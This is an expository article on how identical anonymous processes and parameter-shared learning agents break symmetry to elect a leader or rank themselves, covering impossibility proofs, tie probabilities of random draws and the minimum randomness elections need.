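# Random tie-breaking and leader election among identical agents, from distributed computing to multi-agent learning

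## Leader election, anonymous processes and learning agents: the basic ideas

Leader election is a basic task in distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together by exchanging messages. A group of processes (running programs, each with its own memory) must choose exactly one leader, and every other process must record that it is not the leader. If the processes have serial numbers, the one with the highest number can become the leader. Identical processes have no numbers to compare, so they must use random choices to break the tie.

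Two identical robots stand on opposite sides of a doorway that admits one robot at a time. They run the same program, started with the same memory contents, and each sees a clear doorway with a robot beyond it. If the rule is to advance when the doorway is clear, both advance and block each other. If the rule is to wait while another robot is near, both wait forever. A more complex rule doesn't help if it is fixed. If the rule is to back off for three seconds and then go, both robots still move at the same time and block each other.

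Now suppose each robot has a coin and a lamp. In every round, each robot flips its coin and turns its lamp on for heads. If exactly one lamp is on, the robot with that lamp goes through first. If the lamps match, both robots flip again. Both robots still run the same program, but their flips will eventually differ, which puts them in different states.

According to *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks* (2020), the general leader election problem comes from token ring networks, where only the machine holding the single circulating token could start a transmission. When the token was lost, the machines had to choose exactly one among themselves to issue a replacement. *Deterministic Leader Election Takes Θ(D + log n) Bit Rounds* (Casteigts, Métivier and colleagues, 2016) credits Gérard Le Lann with first formulating the problem in 1977.

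### Anonymous processes and the tasks they face

Anonymous processes run the same program and have no names or numbers to tell them apart. In *Exact Quantum Algorithms for the Leader Election Problem* (2007), each party i has a variable that starts at a constant cᵢ, and the parties are defined as anonymous when cᵢ = cⱼ for all i and j.

The doorway problem comes from symmetry, not from anonymity alone. In a line of three anonymous processes, only the middle one has two neighbours, so the program "lead if you have two neighbours" elects a leader without any coin flips. Aspnes (2026), in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, defines a symmetry as a sorting of the processes into classes. Members of a class run the same code, and whenever two processes are equivalent, each neighbour of one is equivalent to some neighbour of the other. In a ring of anonymous processes, all of them fall into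 one class. Symmetry breaking means getting identical processes into different states or actions. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no deterministic program (one without random draws) can guarantee a single leader when every process is equivalent to at least one other.

Definitions of leader election vary in how much the losers must learn. *Four Shades of Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Networks* (2020) describes a weak version, in which one process outputs "leader" and all the rest output "non-leader". The strong version also requires every process to learn which one leads. This adds little difficulty when processes have names, because the leader can broadcast its own. Without names, a process can identify the leader only by knowing a path to it through the network. Leadership is also meant to be permanent. Aspnes excludes any procedure that might elect two leaders, even if it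 removes the extra one afterwards.

A strict order ranks all agents without ties, so it requires more than choosing a leader. *Silent Self-Stabilizing Ranking* (Berenbrink, Elsässer and colleagues, 2025) states the goal as giving each of n anonymous agents its own rank from 1 to n. Role assignment gives each agent a different part of a joint task. For example, one robot holds the door while another carries the box.

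### From an order to a leader, and back

Once the agents are ordered, the agent with rank 1 leads, and the agent with rank k takes the kth role on a list that every copy of the program contains. The agents can use the same list to convert a role assignment back into an order.

Distinct names are nearly as useful as ranks for choosing a leader, but how agents use them depends on whether they know the size of the group. *On the Self-stabilization of Mobile Robots in Graphs* (Blin, Potop-Butucaru and Tixeuil, 2007) considers k robots moving about a network. If the robots have the names 1 to k and each of them knows k, the robot named k can become the leader without consulting the others. If they know only an upper bound on k, there may be no robot with the highest possible name, so each robot has to collect the others' names and check whether its own is the largest.

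Once there is a leader, putting the agents in order takes more work, since the leader has to deal with its followers separately. In *Naming and Counting in Anonymous Unknown Dynamic Networks* (2012), the leader keeps the number 0 and gives consecutive numbers to its neighbours, who later help to number the rest. In Berenbrink and colleagues' protocol, agents meet in random pairs, and the leader gives an unused rank to each unranked agent it meets. In Blin and colleagues' algorithm, the leader is a robot that leaves a trail through a network without loops. The other robots follow the trail until they are all in one place, where they pick distinct names one after another.

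Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021), in *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing*, observe that nearly all other symmetry-breaking tasks become trivial once a leader exists. Their remark is about networks with separate links. If every message instead reaches every process, a leader that announces "you are number two" would cause all the identical followers to become number two, so the followers need random draws of their own. One way is to elect a leader, set it aside and hold another election among the rest, so that n − 1 elections rank all n processes.

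### Timing, networks and messages

In a synchronous system, time is divided into rounds. In each round, every process computes and sends its messages, and the network delivers all of them before the next round begins. In an asynchronous system, the only guarantee is that each message arrives eventually, after an unknown delay.

In a synchronous system, a process that receives nothing over a link during a round can conclude that the neighbour at the other end sent nothing. In an asynchronous system, a message may still be on its way. The doorway robots also rely on rounds, because they have to compare flips made at the same time. If messages could be delayed, each robot would have to attach a round number to every flip so that the other could match it to its own flip from that round.

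Two network shapes recur in this field. In a ring, each process is linked only to its two neighbours, and in some versions messages travel in only one direction. Theorists have long favoured rings because, as Aspnes explains, they are the simplest networks whose symmetry makes election difficult. In a complete network, every process is linked to every other.

Processes without names can still tell their own links apart using private labels called port numbers. In a complete network of four processes, each has ports 1, 2 and 3. The two ends of a link may have different labels, so a message that one process sends through its port 1 may arrive at another's port 3. Port numbers let a process send different messages to different neighbours, but they don't give any process a name that a third process could use. Fraigniaud and colleagues assume that an adversary picks the labels, so an algorithm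 must work even with the least helpful numbering.

In the broadcast model, processes don't even have ports. Fraigniaud and colleagues describe it as a blackboard that every process writes on during a round and reads at the end. The board doesn't show who wrote each message, and the order of the messages carries no information. Repeated messages remain visible, so a process that wrote 17 and sees 17 twice can conclude that one other process also wrote it, but not which one. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) uses nearly the same model for learning agents, where the sender is hidden but a receiver can count how many agents sent the same message.

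### What "with probability one" promises

Return to the two robots, and suppose that their coins are fair and independent. One round has four equally likely outcomes, two of which are matches, so the robots fail to separate with chance 1/2. To be still undecided after t rounds they need t matches in a row:

P(still undecided after t rounds) = (1/2)ᵗ = 2⁻ᵗ

That is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and less than one in a million after twenty. It never reaches zero, so no fixed number of rounds guarantees that the robots separate. But the chance that they never separate is at most 2⁻ᵗ for every t, so it must be zero. Success "with probability one" means that the chance of never succeeding is zero, even though there is no fixed deadline. An endless run of matching coins is still logically possible.

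With fair coins, the expected number of rounds is the sum of the probabilities that each round takes place, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Biased coins lengthen the wait, but the guarantee that the flips eventually differ still holds. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the two match in a given round with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the average wait grows to about five and a half rounds. But if both robots read their flips from the same source, every flip matches and they remain stuck in the doorway.

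The robots could also set a deadline by flipping at most ten times and then advancing regardless. They would then always act within ten rounds, but would collide in one case in 1,024. Computer scientists call the original procedure, which flips until the coins differ, a Las Vegas algorithm, and the version with a cut-off a Monte Carlo algorithm. Casteigts and colleagues define a Las Vegas algorithm as one that always gives a correct result and in general ends with probability one, and a Monte Carlo algorithm as one that always ends but may be wrong. Definitions vary, however. *Anonymous Processors with Synchronous Shared Memory* (2015) requires a Monte Carlo algorithm to end only with probability one, but also requires its chance of error to shrink towards zero as the input grows. *Exact Quantum Algorithms for the Leader Election Problem* uses "exact" to mean solving a problem in bounded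 time and without error.

Elections also differ in whether the processes can tell that the election is over. After a terminating election, every process knows that the result is final. The robots' election is of this kind, since each robot sees both lamps. An eventual election reaches a single leader and keeps it, but no process can tell when this has happened. Before then, a process may become leader and later lose that status, which is why *Time and Communication Complexity of Leader Election in Anonymous Networks* (2021) distinguishes "revocable" election from the standard, irrevocable kind. An eventual election is of little use at a doorway, because a robot that goes through on a provisional result may meet another robot acting on a different one.

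### Agents that learn their program

So far, a person has written the program that the agents run. In reinforcement learning, a training procedure instead adjusts an agent's behaviour to raise a numerical reward. Cooperative multi-agent learning does this for a team that shares one reward.

An observation is the information an agent receives at a given moment, such as a camera image or the positions of its teammates. A policy is the rule that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. A policy is deterministic if, for each observation, it gives one action probability 1. The policy is usually a neural network, whose parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses π_θᵢ(aⁱ | oⁱ) for the probability that agent i, with parameters θᵢ, takes action aⁱ after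 observation oⁱ.

With parameter sharing, engineers train one network and run a copy of it in every agent, so θ₁ = θ₂ = … = θₙ. This keeps the model small. Patil and colleagues add that it reduces the experience needed for training and scales easily to larger teams, and they describe it as the standard choice for teams of identical agents.

Sharing one policy also makes the agents anonymous processes, unless their observations include something like an agent number. Patil and colleagues define symmetry breaking here as the ability of agents with one shared policy to produce different action probabilities even though their observations have the same structure. Since the policy and the inputs match, any difference has to come from inside the agents, for instance from a random number that each has drawn.

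Fu and colleagues use a very small game to isolate the difficulty. In the XOR game, two players each choose one of two actions at the same moment, and the game is over after that one choice. Both receive the payoff in the table:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 1 | 0 |

The name abbreviates "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If A means "advance" and B means "wait", the table describes the doorway. Neither action is better than the other. The game has two perfect outcomes of equal value, and the players' only problem is to choose the same one.

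How the players use randomness makes a large difference. With private randomness, each agent makes a random draw and acts on it without first showing it to the others. Agents that share a policy win the two-player game at most half the time this way. With exchanged draws, the agents independently draw random numbers and show them to one another before acting, as the robots did with their lamps.

The game extends to n players and k actions, where k ≥ n. The players win only if they all choose different actions. With three players and three actions, six of the 27 possible combinations win. When k = n, each action serves as a role, and every winning combination assigns each role to exactly one player.

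## Why identical deterministic processes cannot choose a leader

The doorway robots fail because any fixed rule gives both of them the same move at the same moment. The general proof extends this to any number of processes, round by round. Take a synchronous ring of n anonymous processes in which each one sends a message to its clockwise neighbour in every round. Number them 0 to n − 1 for the purposes of the proof, although the processes can't read these numbers. Let sᵢ(t) be the state of process i after t rounds, meaning everything in its memory. A deterministic program then amounts to two fixed functions. One of them, g, turns a state into an outgoing message. The other, f, turns a state and an incoming message into the next state:

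sᵢ(t + 1) = f( sᵢ(t), g(sᵢ₋₁(t)) )

All the processes start in the same state. Suppose they are all in state s after t rounds. Then every process sends the message g(s), so every process receives g(s) and moves to the state f(s, g(s)). They are therefore in the same state after t + 1 rounds, and by induction after every round. Whether a process has declared itself leader is part of its state, so if one process declares itself leader, all n do so in the same round.

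The argument holds for any f and g, so the processes may have unlimited memory, remember every message and know n. Two-way links don't help, because the adversary that picks the port numbers can give every clockwise link the number 1 and every anticlockwise link the number 2. Unpredictable delays don't help either, because a program for an asynchronous ring has to work under every pattern of delays, including the one in which each message takes exactly one round. In *A Bridge between the Asynchronous Message Passing Model and Local Computations*, Chalopin and Métivier show directly for asynchronous messages that no deterministic program elects a leader between two anonymous processes or in an anonymous ring of known size.

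Aspnes points out that, by the same proof, even a program that uses random draws cannot guarantee that the robots will elect a leader by a fixed deadline. Suppose a program flipped coins and always elected a leader within 100 rounds. It would have to succeed even if every coin landed heads. Replacing each flip with "heads" would then give a deterministic program that elects a leader within 100 rounds, which is impossible.

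### Angluin's ring of four

Angluin (1980) gave the original proof in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, for a setting that makes election easier. Her processes interact in pairs, and an interaction breaks the symmetry between the two neighbours that take part, as Casteigts, Métivier and Robson (2021) explain in *Revisiting the Role of Coverings in Anonymous Networks*. Two processes on their own could therefore elect a leader in one step, but a ring of four can never elect one. Itai and Rodeh summarise her reason in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, which is that processes on opposite sides of the ring are always in the same state.

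Suppose the processes are A, B, C and D, in order around the ring. A and B interact first, which leaves A in state x and B in state y. C and D may interact next. They start in the same states as A and B did, so C can end in x and D in y. If B then interacts with C, D can interact with A in the same way. After each such pair of steps, A matches C and B matches D. Every step can have a twin like this because each link in a ring of four has an opposite link that touches neither of its processes. If A becomes leader in one step, C becomes leader in the twin step, so a run scheduled this way either ends with two leaders or never ends.

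A ring of three has no twin steps, since any two of its links share a process. Boldi, Shammah and colleagues note in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks* that Angluin's theorem rules out elections in rings of composite length, such as four, six or nine. The question stayed open for prime lengths until James Burns and Jan Pachl found an election algorithm for processes that act one at a time. If the processes act in synchronous rounds, election is also impossible in rings of three or five.

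### When two processes look the same to every program

In a less regular network, some processes may be distinguishable and others not. The standard tool for determining which is the view. *Symmetry and Computability in Anonymous Networks* (Kranakis, 1996) defines a process's view as an infinite tree with the process at its root. Each of the process's links becomes a branch labelled with the port numbers at both ends of the link, and the branch leads to the neighbour's own view, which is built the same way.

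Information crosses one link per round, so after t rounds a process can have received information from at most the first t levels of its view. Two processes with equal views receive equal messages in every synchronous round and stay in equal states forever. Comparing two views to a finite depth is enough to check whether they are equal. Kranakis cites a theorem by Nancy Norris that, in a network of n processes, two views that agree down to depth n − 1 agree at every depth.

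For example, four processes might be connected in a line, A–B–C–D, with B and C both using port 1 for the link between them and port 2 for the link to the end. From either one, port 2 leads to a process with no other links, and port 1 leads to a process with the same surroundings as its own. B and C therefore have equal views, as do A and D, so any deterministic program elects an even number of leaders.

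If B and C instead both use port 1 for the link on their right, C's port 1 leads to an end of the line, while B's leads to a process with two neighbours. The rule "lead if your port 1 leads to an end" then elects C alone. This rule depends on how the ports are labelled, so a program that must work with every labelling can't use it.

Angluin approached the same question through coverings. A network covers a smaller one if each of its processes has a counterpart in the smaller network, and the neighbours of each process correspond one to one to the neighbours of its counterpart. In an example from Boldi and colleagues, a ring of eight covers a ring of four. The large ring wraps twice around the small one, so processes 1 and 5 both lie over process 1, processes 2 and 6 lie over process 2, and so on. Angluin's lifting lemma is that whatever a program does on the smaller network, it can do on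 the larger one, with each process acting as its counterpart does. If the program elects process 1 on the small ring, then processes 1 and 5 both become leaders on the large one. In a connected network, every counterpart has the same number of processes lying over it, so electing a different process would produce just as many leaders.

A simpler test, based on symmetries of the whole network, detects only some of the networks where electing a leader is impossible. A symmetry is a way of rearranging the processes that preserves every link and any port numbers at its ends. If each process has a symmetry that moves it, no synchronous program can elect a leader. Boldi and colleagues call the converse a natural conjecture and refute it with a network in which no symmetry moves one of the processes. They prove that no deterministic program can elect a leader there. Processes can only compare their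 surroundings link by link, and these can match even when no symmetry swaps the processes.

### Which networks allow an election

A property called symmetricity is central to Yamashita and Kameda's analysis of anonymous networks in *Computing on anonymous networks. II. Decision and membership problems* (1996). For any port numbering, every view in the network belongs to the same number of processes. Symmetricity is the largest value of that number over all port numberings. It is 2 for the line of four processes and n for a ring of n processes. If the processes know n, a deterministic program can elect a leader under every port numbering exactly when the symmetricity is 1.

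Chalopin and Métivier express the same condition through coverings. They replace each link with two arrows, one in each direction. An election is possible exactly when the resulting network does not cover a smaller one in a way that keeps each arrow paired with its opposite. The smaller network may contain loops, which are arrows from a process to itself. Casteigts and colleagues use two processes joined by one link to show why loops are necessary. This pair can't elect a leader, yet it covers no smaller network without loops. With loops allowed, it covers a single process that sends messages to itself. In synchronous rounds, each of the two processes receives exactly what it has just sent, so it can't tell whether the message came from its neighbour or from itself.

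Boldi and colleagues give conditions for electing a leader in eighteen models, which differ in their timing and in what processes know about their ports. Their method sorts the processes into classes so that any two members of a class receive messages from the same classes, in the same numbers and over links with the same labels. In synchronous rounds, an election is possible exactly when every such sorting leaves at least one process alone in its class.

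Port numbers can determine whether an election is possible. Consider a network with two processes on the left and three on the right, where every process on the left is linked to every process on the right. Without port numbers, a process can only send the same message to all its neighbours. The two on the left then always match, as do the three on the right, so an election is impossible. With port numbers, each process on the right can send "1" through its port 1 and "2" through its port 2. The two processes on the left receive three "1"s between them, so exactly one of them gets at least two and becomes the leader, however the adversary assigns the port numbers. Boldi and colleagues prove that with port numbers, a network of this kind with i processes on one side and j on the other allows an election exactly when i and j have no common divisor above 1.

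In a complete network, ports do not help with the election. If n processes are arranged in a circle so that port k of each process leads to the process k places clockwise, all the views are equal, and no deterministic program can elect a leader in synchronous rounds for any n above 1. The same result follows more directly in the broadcast model, because in every round the processes write n copies of one message and then read the same board.

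The conditions change if processes act one at a time. Two neighbours can then reach different states, because whichever acts first finds that the other has not yet acted. For networks with two-way links, a class now blocks an election only if no two of its members are neighbours. The ring of four splits into two pairs of opposite processes, so an election is still impossible there. An election is possible in a ring of three, and in any other complete network, because every two processes are neighbours. Kranakis reports that Angluin's pairwise model also allows a complete network to establish a centre.

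When an election is possible in synchronous rounds, the processes can find the leader by exchanging their views. Once the views are deep enough, each process works out which ones occur only once, and the process whose unique view comes first in a fixed order becomes the leader. If the links run both ways and the processes know n, they can also detect that an election is impossible. Sending views can require large messages, however. Chalopin and Métivier note that messages in Yamashita and Kameda's algorithm can reach a size of 2ⁿ. In Chalopin and Métivier's algorithm, message size grows no faster than m log n, where m is the number of links.

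### Names, irregular networks and wake-up times

The ring proof assumes that all processes start in the same state, and it relies on equal messages to keep their states equal. Unique names make the states differ from round 0, so an election is possible even in a regular ring. An irregular network can make the messages differ. In a line of three processes, for example, the middle one receives two messages and the others receive one.

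Differences in timing can also separate identical processes, and in some radio networks nothing else can. In the model of *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks*, a radio hears a message only if it is listening and exactly one of its neighbours is transmitting. If several transmit at once, it hears noise. If all the radios wake in the same round, they all transmit or all listen in every later round, so none of them ever hears anything. An irregular network doesn't help, because the radios can't exchange the messages that would reveal its shape.

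If one of two radios wakes earlier, a short program can elect a leader. A radio that wakes by itself transmits in the next round and becomes the leader, and a radio woken by a message becomes a follower. The early radio therefore wakes the late one and leads. If they wake together, both transmit and become leaders. Larger networks can require a program made for their particular layout and wake-up times. The paper gives an efficient test of whether such a program exists, and a way to construct it. But no single program works in every case where an election is possible, even among networks of only four radios.

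Real machines rarely act at exactly the same instant. Boldi and colleagues observe that if processors run at random speeds in continuous time, two events coincide exactly with probability zero. This reasonably justifies models in which processes act one at a time, but the impossibility result still matters because these models rely on randomness in the hardware instead of the program. A shared clock removes that randomness. Blanchard and Guerraoui, in *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity*, also use time, and find that it lets anonymous processes obtain distinct identifiers under weaker assumptions than an irregular network or unbiased, independent random bits.

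### Tasks that symmetry does not prevent

Identical processes can still agree on a common value if none of them crashes. In the consensus task, each process starts with an input, and all must output the same value, which must be one of the inputs. Fraigniaud and colleagues note that this task has a deterministic solution when there are no faults. In a ring of known size n, each process sends its input clockwise and passes on whatever it receives. After n − 1 rounds, every process has received all the inputs, and each outputs the largest. The task is even easier when all the inputs are equal, because it requires equal outputs.

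Kranakis gives a general rule for rings of known size whose processes agree on which way is clockwise. The processes can compute any yes-or-no function of their inputs whose value stays the same when every input moves one place around the ring. For example, they can compute whether any process has a 1. The rule does not cover whether process 3 has a 1, because that answer can change when the inputs move. In the same way, the two robots can agree to meet at the doorway at noon, but not on which of them will go through first.

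In a network without cycles, a deterministic program can always narrow the candidates to one process or two neighbours. Casteigts and colleagues describe a method in which each process waits until it has heard from all its neighbours but one, then sends a message to that one. Processes at the ends have only one neighbour, so they send at once. If a process hears from all its neighbours before it has sent anything, it becomes the leader. Otherwise, two neighbours receive messages from each other and become co-leaders. In the line of four, A sends to B and D sends to C. If B and C then send to each other at the same moment, they become co-leaders, and under the symmetric labelling no deterministic program is guaranteed to choose between them.

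## How random draws produce a strict order, and how much randomness that takes

Two neighbours that no deterministic program can separate, such as B and C in the line of four, can each draw a random number and send it to the other. The one with the larger number leads. The same method can rank a group of n agents. Every agent draws a number and shares it with the others, and each agent sorts all the numbers from largest (rank 1) to smallest (rank n). This works unless two agents draw the same number.

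### How likely a tie is

Suppose that each of n agents draws k random bits, which gives 2ᵏ equally likely values. One agent can draw anything, the next has to avoid one value, the next has to avoid two, and so on. Therefore

P(all n draws differ) = ∏ (1 − i/2ᵏ), for i from 0 to n − 1

If eight agents each draw eight random bits, the probability that all their values differ is 256/256 × 255/256 × … × 249/256 ≈ 0.895. About one exchange in ten contains a tie, even though there are 32 times as many possible values as agents, because any of the 28 pairs of agents can match. With 32 bits each, the chance of a tie falls to about one in 153 million.

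Counting pairs also gives a rule for choosing k. Each pair matches with chance 1/2ᵏ, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance of a tie is at most n(n − 1)/2ᵏ⁺¹. To keep it below a chosen limit δ, the agents need

k ≥ log₂( n(n − 1) / 2δ )

Eight agents need 25 random bits each to keep the chance of a tie below one in a million per exchange. Each additional bit per agent halves that chance, and a group twice as large needs about two more bits per agent to keep the same chance. For large groups, a convenient length is k = 3 log₂ n, which keeps the chance of a tie below 1/n. Kowalski, Krysta and Kutten (2025), in *What Is the Minimum Number of Random Bits Required for Computability*, use this length for the last few candidates in one of their elections.

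Patil and colleagues argue that the product is also the best possible chance of winning the XOR game with n players and n actions, if each player shares k bits. Their proof counts every tie as a collision. That is correct if players with equal bits must act alike, but players who can make another private draw when they act can avoid some of those collisions. For example, two players who each share one bit draw different bits half the time. If they flip private coins after a tie, they also win half of the remaining games, which raises their chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4.

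### Why computer numbers tie and real numbers do not

If the agents could draw real numbers between 0 and 1, ties would have probability zero. Once one agent has drawn x, the chance that another draws a number within a distance d of x is at most 2d. An exact match is within every distance, however small, so its chance is zero. A group has a finite number of pairs, so the chance that any pair matches is also zero. Patil and colleagues rely on this when they state that such draws give a strict order with probability one.

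A random draw on a computer can take only a finite number of values. Most software draws a random integer and divides it by a larger fixed integer b, which gives at most b different results (Goualard, 2020, *Generating Random Floating-Point Numbers by Dividing Integers*). Single precision, a 32-bit format common in neural networks, has 24 significant bits, so evenly spaced draws can take at most 2²⁴ values, or about 16.8 million. Rust's rand library uses 24 random bits for this format and 53 for the 64-bit format. In *How does torch.rand() sample from uniform distribution?*, a forum thread about the neural-network library PyTorch, a user found older code that keeps 24 random bits and reproduced the library's output with it.

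With 24-bit draws, eight agents tie about once in 600,000 exchanges. Ties can still matter if the agents exchange draws often. Patil and colleagues' agents draw new numbers at every time step, and some of their simulated episodes last 400 steps, so a team of eight would tie about once in 1,500 of those episodes. The tie would usually last only one step, because the agents then draw again.

Other software can produce ties far more often. Goualard notes that the C standard allows the language's basic random function to return as few as 32,768 different values. Eight agents using such a function would tie about once in 1,170 exchanges, even if they stored the results in a 64-bit format. Rounding can also create ties. If a program divides a 32-bit random integer by 2³² and stores the result in single precision, several different integers round to the same number. The agents can avoid this by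 comparing the integers directly.

### Redrawing after a tie

The agents see one another's draws, so they all notice a tie and can draw again. Let p be the chance that all the draws differ. If the new draws are independent of the old ones, the chance of still having a tie after t attempts is (1 − p)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows, so the agents obtain a strict order with probability one. With eight agents and eight bits, the chance of three failures in a row is about one in 870, and the average number of attempts is 1/p ≈ 1.12. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe the same method for choosing a leader on a ring, where the processes pick new numbers and restart if there is no single maximum.

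If all the agents redraw after a tie, a strict order requires at least as many possible values as agents. If three agents draw one bit each, at least two will match every time. Redrawing only among the tied agents works better. If the draws are 9, 7, 7 and 4, the agents with 9 and 4 keep ranks 1 and 4, and the other two draw again for ranks 2 and 3.

With this method, even one bit per round is enough. In each round, every agent still in a tie adds a random bit to its string, so two given agents remain tied after t rounds with probability 2⁻ᵗ. The probability that any pair remains tied is at most n(n − 1)/2ᵗ⁺¹. This bound drops below 1/2 after about 2 log₂ n rounds and halves with every further round.

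### A leader needs fewer bits than a strict order

To choose a leader, the agents only need a unique maximum. Draws of 9, 4, 4 and 4 elect a leader at once, although they don't rank the other three. If M = 2ᵏ and the possible values are 0 to M − 1, any of the n agents can hold the maximum m, and the other n − 1 must all draw something lower. Adding up the cases gives

P(unique maximum) = (n/Mⁿ) × (0ⁿ⁻¹ + 1ⁿ⁻¹ + … + (M − 1)ⁿ⁻¹)

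For eight agents drawing eight random bits each, the chance of a unique maximum is about 0.984, compared with 0.895 for a strict order. When ties are rare, the chance of a tie for the maximum is about n/2ᵏ⁺¹, while the chance of a tie anywhere is about n²/2ᵏ⁺¹. The agents therefore need about log₂ n more bits each to rank themselves as reliably as they can choose a leader. If 1,000 agents accept a failure rate of one in a million, they need 29 bits each to choose a leader and 39 to rank themselves in one exchange.

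With separate links, the leader can number the others without these extra bits, but under broadcast the followers still have to draw random bits.

### How to elect a leader with fewer draws

Ordinary computers can generate random bits easily, but some devices can't. Kowalski and colleagues consider sensors and programmable materials with very little memory. These devices can't carry an instrument that measures radioactive decay or run a good pseudorandom generator, but a manufacturer might be able to build a single random bit into each one.

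If 1,024 agents each draw 3 log₂ n = 30 bits, the group uses 30,720 bits. Most are unnecessary for choosing a leader, because an agent can stop drawing once it is eliminated. *How to select a loser* (Prodinger, 1993) analyses a simple method of this kind for choosing one of N people. In each round, everyone still in flips a fair coin, and those who throw 0 continue to the next round. If nobody throws 0, the same people repeat the round. The process stops when one person is left, after about log₂ N + 1/2 rounds on average.

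The average number of flips is exactly 2N. If half the group drops out in each round, the estimated total is N + N/2 + N/4 + … = 2N, and the two corrections to this estimate cancel. With probability 1/2ᴺ, no agent throws 0, and repeating the round takes another 2N flips on average. With probability N/2ᴺ, exactly one agent throws 0, and the process ends immediately, saving the two flips that the estimate allows for that agent. For 1,024 agents, the average is 2,048 flips.

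Kowalski and colleagues use a variant in which the smaller group continues, whichever bit it drew. If the groups are the same size, the agents who drew 1 continue. Suppose three of eight agents draw 1 and five draw 0. The three draw again, and if one draws 1 and two draw 0, the one becomes leader after 8 + 3 = 11 draws. In a large group the two halves are almost equal, so the total number of draws is still close to 2n. Prodinger had raised this variant as an open question, and Gołębiewski and Zagórski (2012), in *On Greedy Trie Execution*, proved a lower bound on the number of rounds it takes.

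Earlier elections used more bits. Kowalski and colleagues report that Yehuda Afek and Yossi Matias's 1994 election used about 4n fair bits on average. Each process flips coins to set the length of its random name, then flips more to produce the name. The average is low because most names are short, but a single process may need around log n bits.

Itai and Rodeh's election on a large ring takes about 1.58n flips of a biased coin on average. When a candidates remain, each stays in with chance 1/a. All n processes flip at the start, and there is a chance of about 1/e ≈ 0.37 that none stays in and all n have to flip again. It therefore takes 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58 attempts on average until at least one stays in. Only a few candidates usually remain after that, so later flips add little to the total. A process can simulate each biased flip with about two fair bits on average, by comparing its bits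 with the binary digits of 1/a until they differ, so the election uses roughly 3.2n fair bits. Kowalski and colleagues list about 2.44n biased flips for this election, but in Itai and Rodeh's paper 2.44n is the average number of bits that the processes send to one another.

### One bit per agent

Kowalski and colleagues prove that some networks of n agents cannot elect a leader with fewer than n random bits in total. In a complete network, an adversary can number the ports so that all the agents stay in the same state until the first random draw. Because they run the same program, they all make that draw in the same round, which uses at least n bits. The same is true of many other networks where every agent has the same number of links. A star needs no random bits, because the agent at its centre can become the leader.

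One bit per agent can also be enough, even though a bit has only two values, because port numbers let the agents reuse one another's bits. Suppose four agents stand in a circle, each linked to the other three, with port 1 leading one place clockwise, port 2 two places and port 3 three places. Each agent draws a bit, sends it to the others, and writes down its own bit followed by those it receives through ports 1, 2 and 3. If the bits around the circle are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the agents write down 1000, 0001, 0010 and 0100. All four strings differ, so they put the agents in a strict order. This works for 12 of the 16 possible combinations of bits and fails for the other four, in which the bits are all equal or alternate around the circle.

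Under broadcast, agents that draw the same bit remain identical. If each agent draws one bit, they can elect a leader only if one agent's bit differs from all the others. The probability of this is 1/2 with four agents and 1/16 with eight. One bit per agent can never strictly rank more than two agents.

Kowalski and colleagues' algorithm for complete networks reuses bits in the same way. The agents compare their strings, and the smallest group with identical strings continues to another round. If every round reduces the candidates to at most 1/m of their number, the total is about n × m/(m − 1) bits. For m = 3 this is 1.5n, and it approaches n as m grows. The number of rounds grows only with log n if messages can be of any size. However, their general proof for m of 4 or more applies only to networks with more than 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ agents, so it doesn't guarantee the same performance in real networks,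 though they may achieve it.

For general networks, they have another algorithm that uses exactly one bit per agent. A message starts from every agent and follows a fixed route that visits the whole network, collecting the bits of the agents it passes. These bits form a long name, and the agent with the highest name leads. The route must work in any network up to a given size, and its length is a high power of that size. They call the resulting running time impractically high.

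The algorithm also fails occasionally, and the agents can't redraw because each has used its only random bit. Kowalski and colleagues bound the probability of failure by n²/2ⁿᐟ²⁺¹. For 100 agents this is less than one in 200 billion, but for eight agents the bound is 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Any one-bit method has trouble with small groups, because all the bits match with probability 2/2ⁿ, and in a symmetric network the agents then remain identical. Two robots with one bit each would be stuck at the doorway half the time.

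### Agents that share a source of randomness

The calculations so far assume that each agent's draws are independent of everyone else's. Fraigniaud and colleagues drop this assumption and model agents that each read their bits from one of several independent sources, so agents with the same source always receive the same bits. This happens in practice, and they cite findings that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same keys for secure remote login. Another study they cite found that one in 172 RSA certificates online had a key sharing a factor with another certificate's key, which lets an attacker break both.

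Their analysis starts from a zero-one law for leader election and other symmetry-breaking tasks without inputs. If the agents work in synchronous rounds, make no errors and keep receiving new random bits, the chance that they have solved the task approaches either 0 or 1 over time. The proof resembles the argument for redrawing. If success is possible, some finite sequence of bits leads to it. Let t be the length of that sequence and q its chance of appearing in any block of t rounds. The agents can treat each block as a fresh start, so the chance that the sequence is missing from the first j blocks is (1 − q)ʲ, which shrinks to zero. Finding one such sequence therefore proves that a group can elect a leader with probability one.

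Under broadcast, the agents can elect a leader with probability one exactly when at least one of them has a source to itself. Two agents that share a source draw the same bits and read the same board, so they are always in the same state and neither can become the only leader. An agent with its own source will eventually have a string that no other agent has. With s sources, the probability that this has happened after t rounds is at least 1 − (s − 1)/2ᵗ. The agents then elect the owner of a string that occurs only once. By the same reasoning, they can obtain a strict order only if every agent has its own source.

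Separate links allow an election in more cases, because port numbers can distinguish agents that draw the same bits. For complete networks, Fraigniaud and colleagues count the agents that use each source of random bits. They prove that the agents can elect a leader under every port numbering exactly when the greatest common divisor of these counts is 1.

Suppose two agents use source X and three use source Y. After enough rounds, the sources have produced different bits, and the agents know which group they are in. Each X agent then asks a Y agent to be its partner. If both ask the same Y agent, it accepts the request that arrives through its lower-numbered port, and the other X agent has to ask again. In the end both X agents have partners, and the one Y agent left over becomes the leader.

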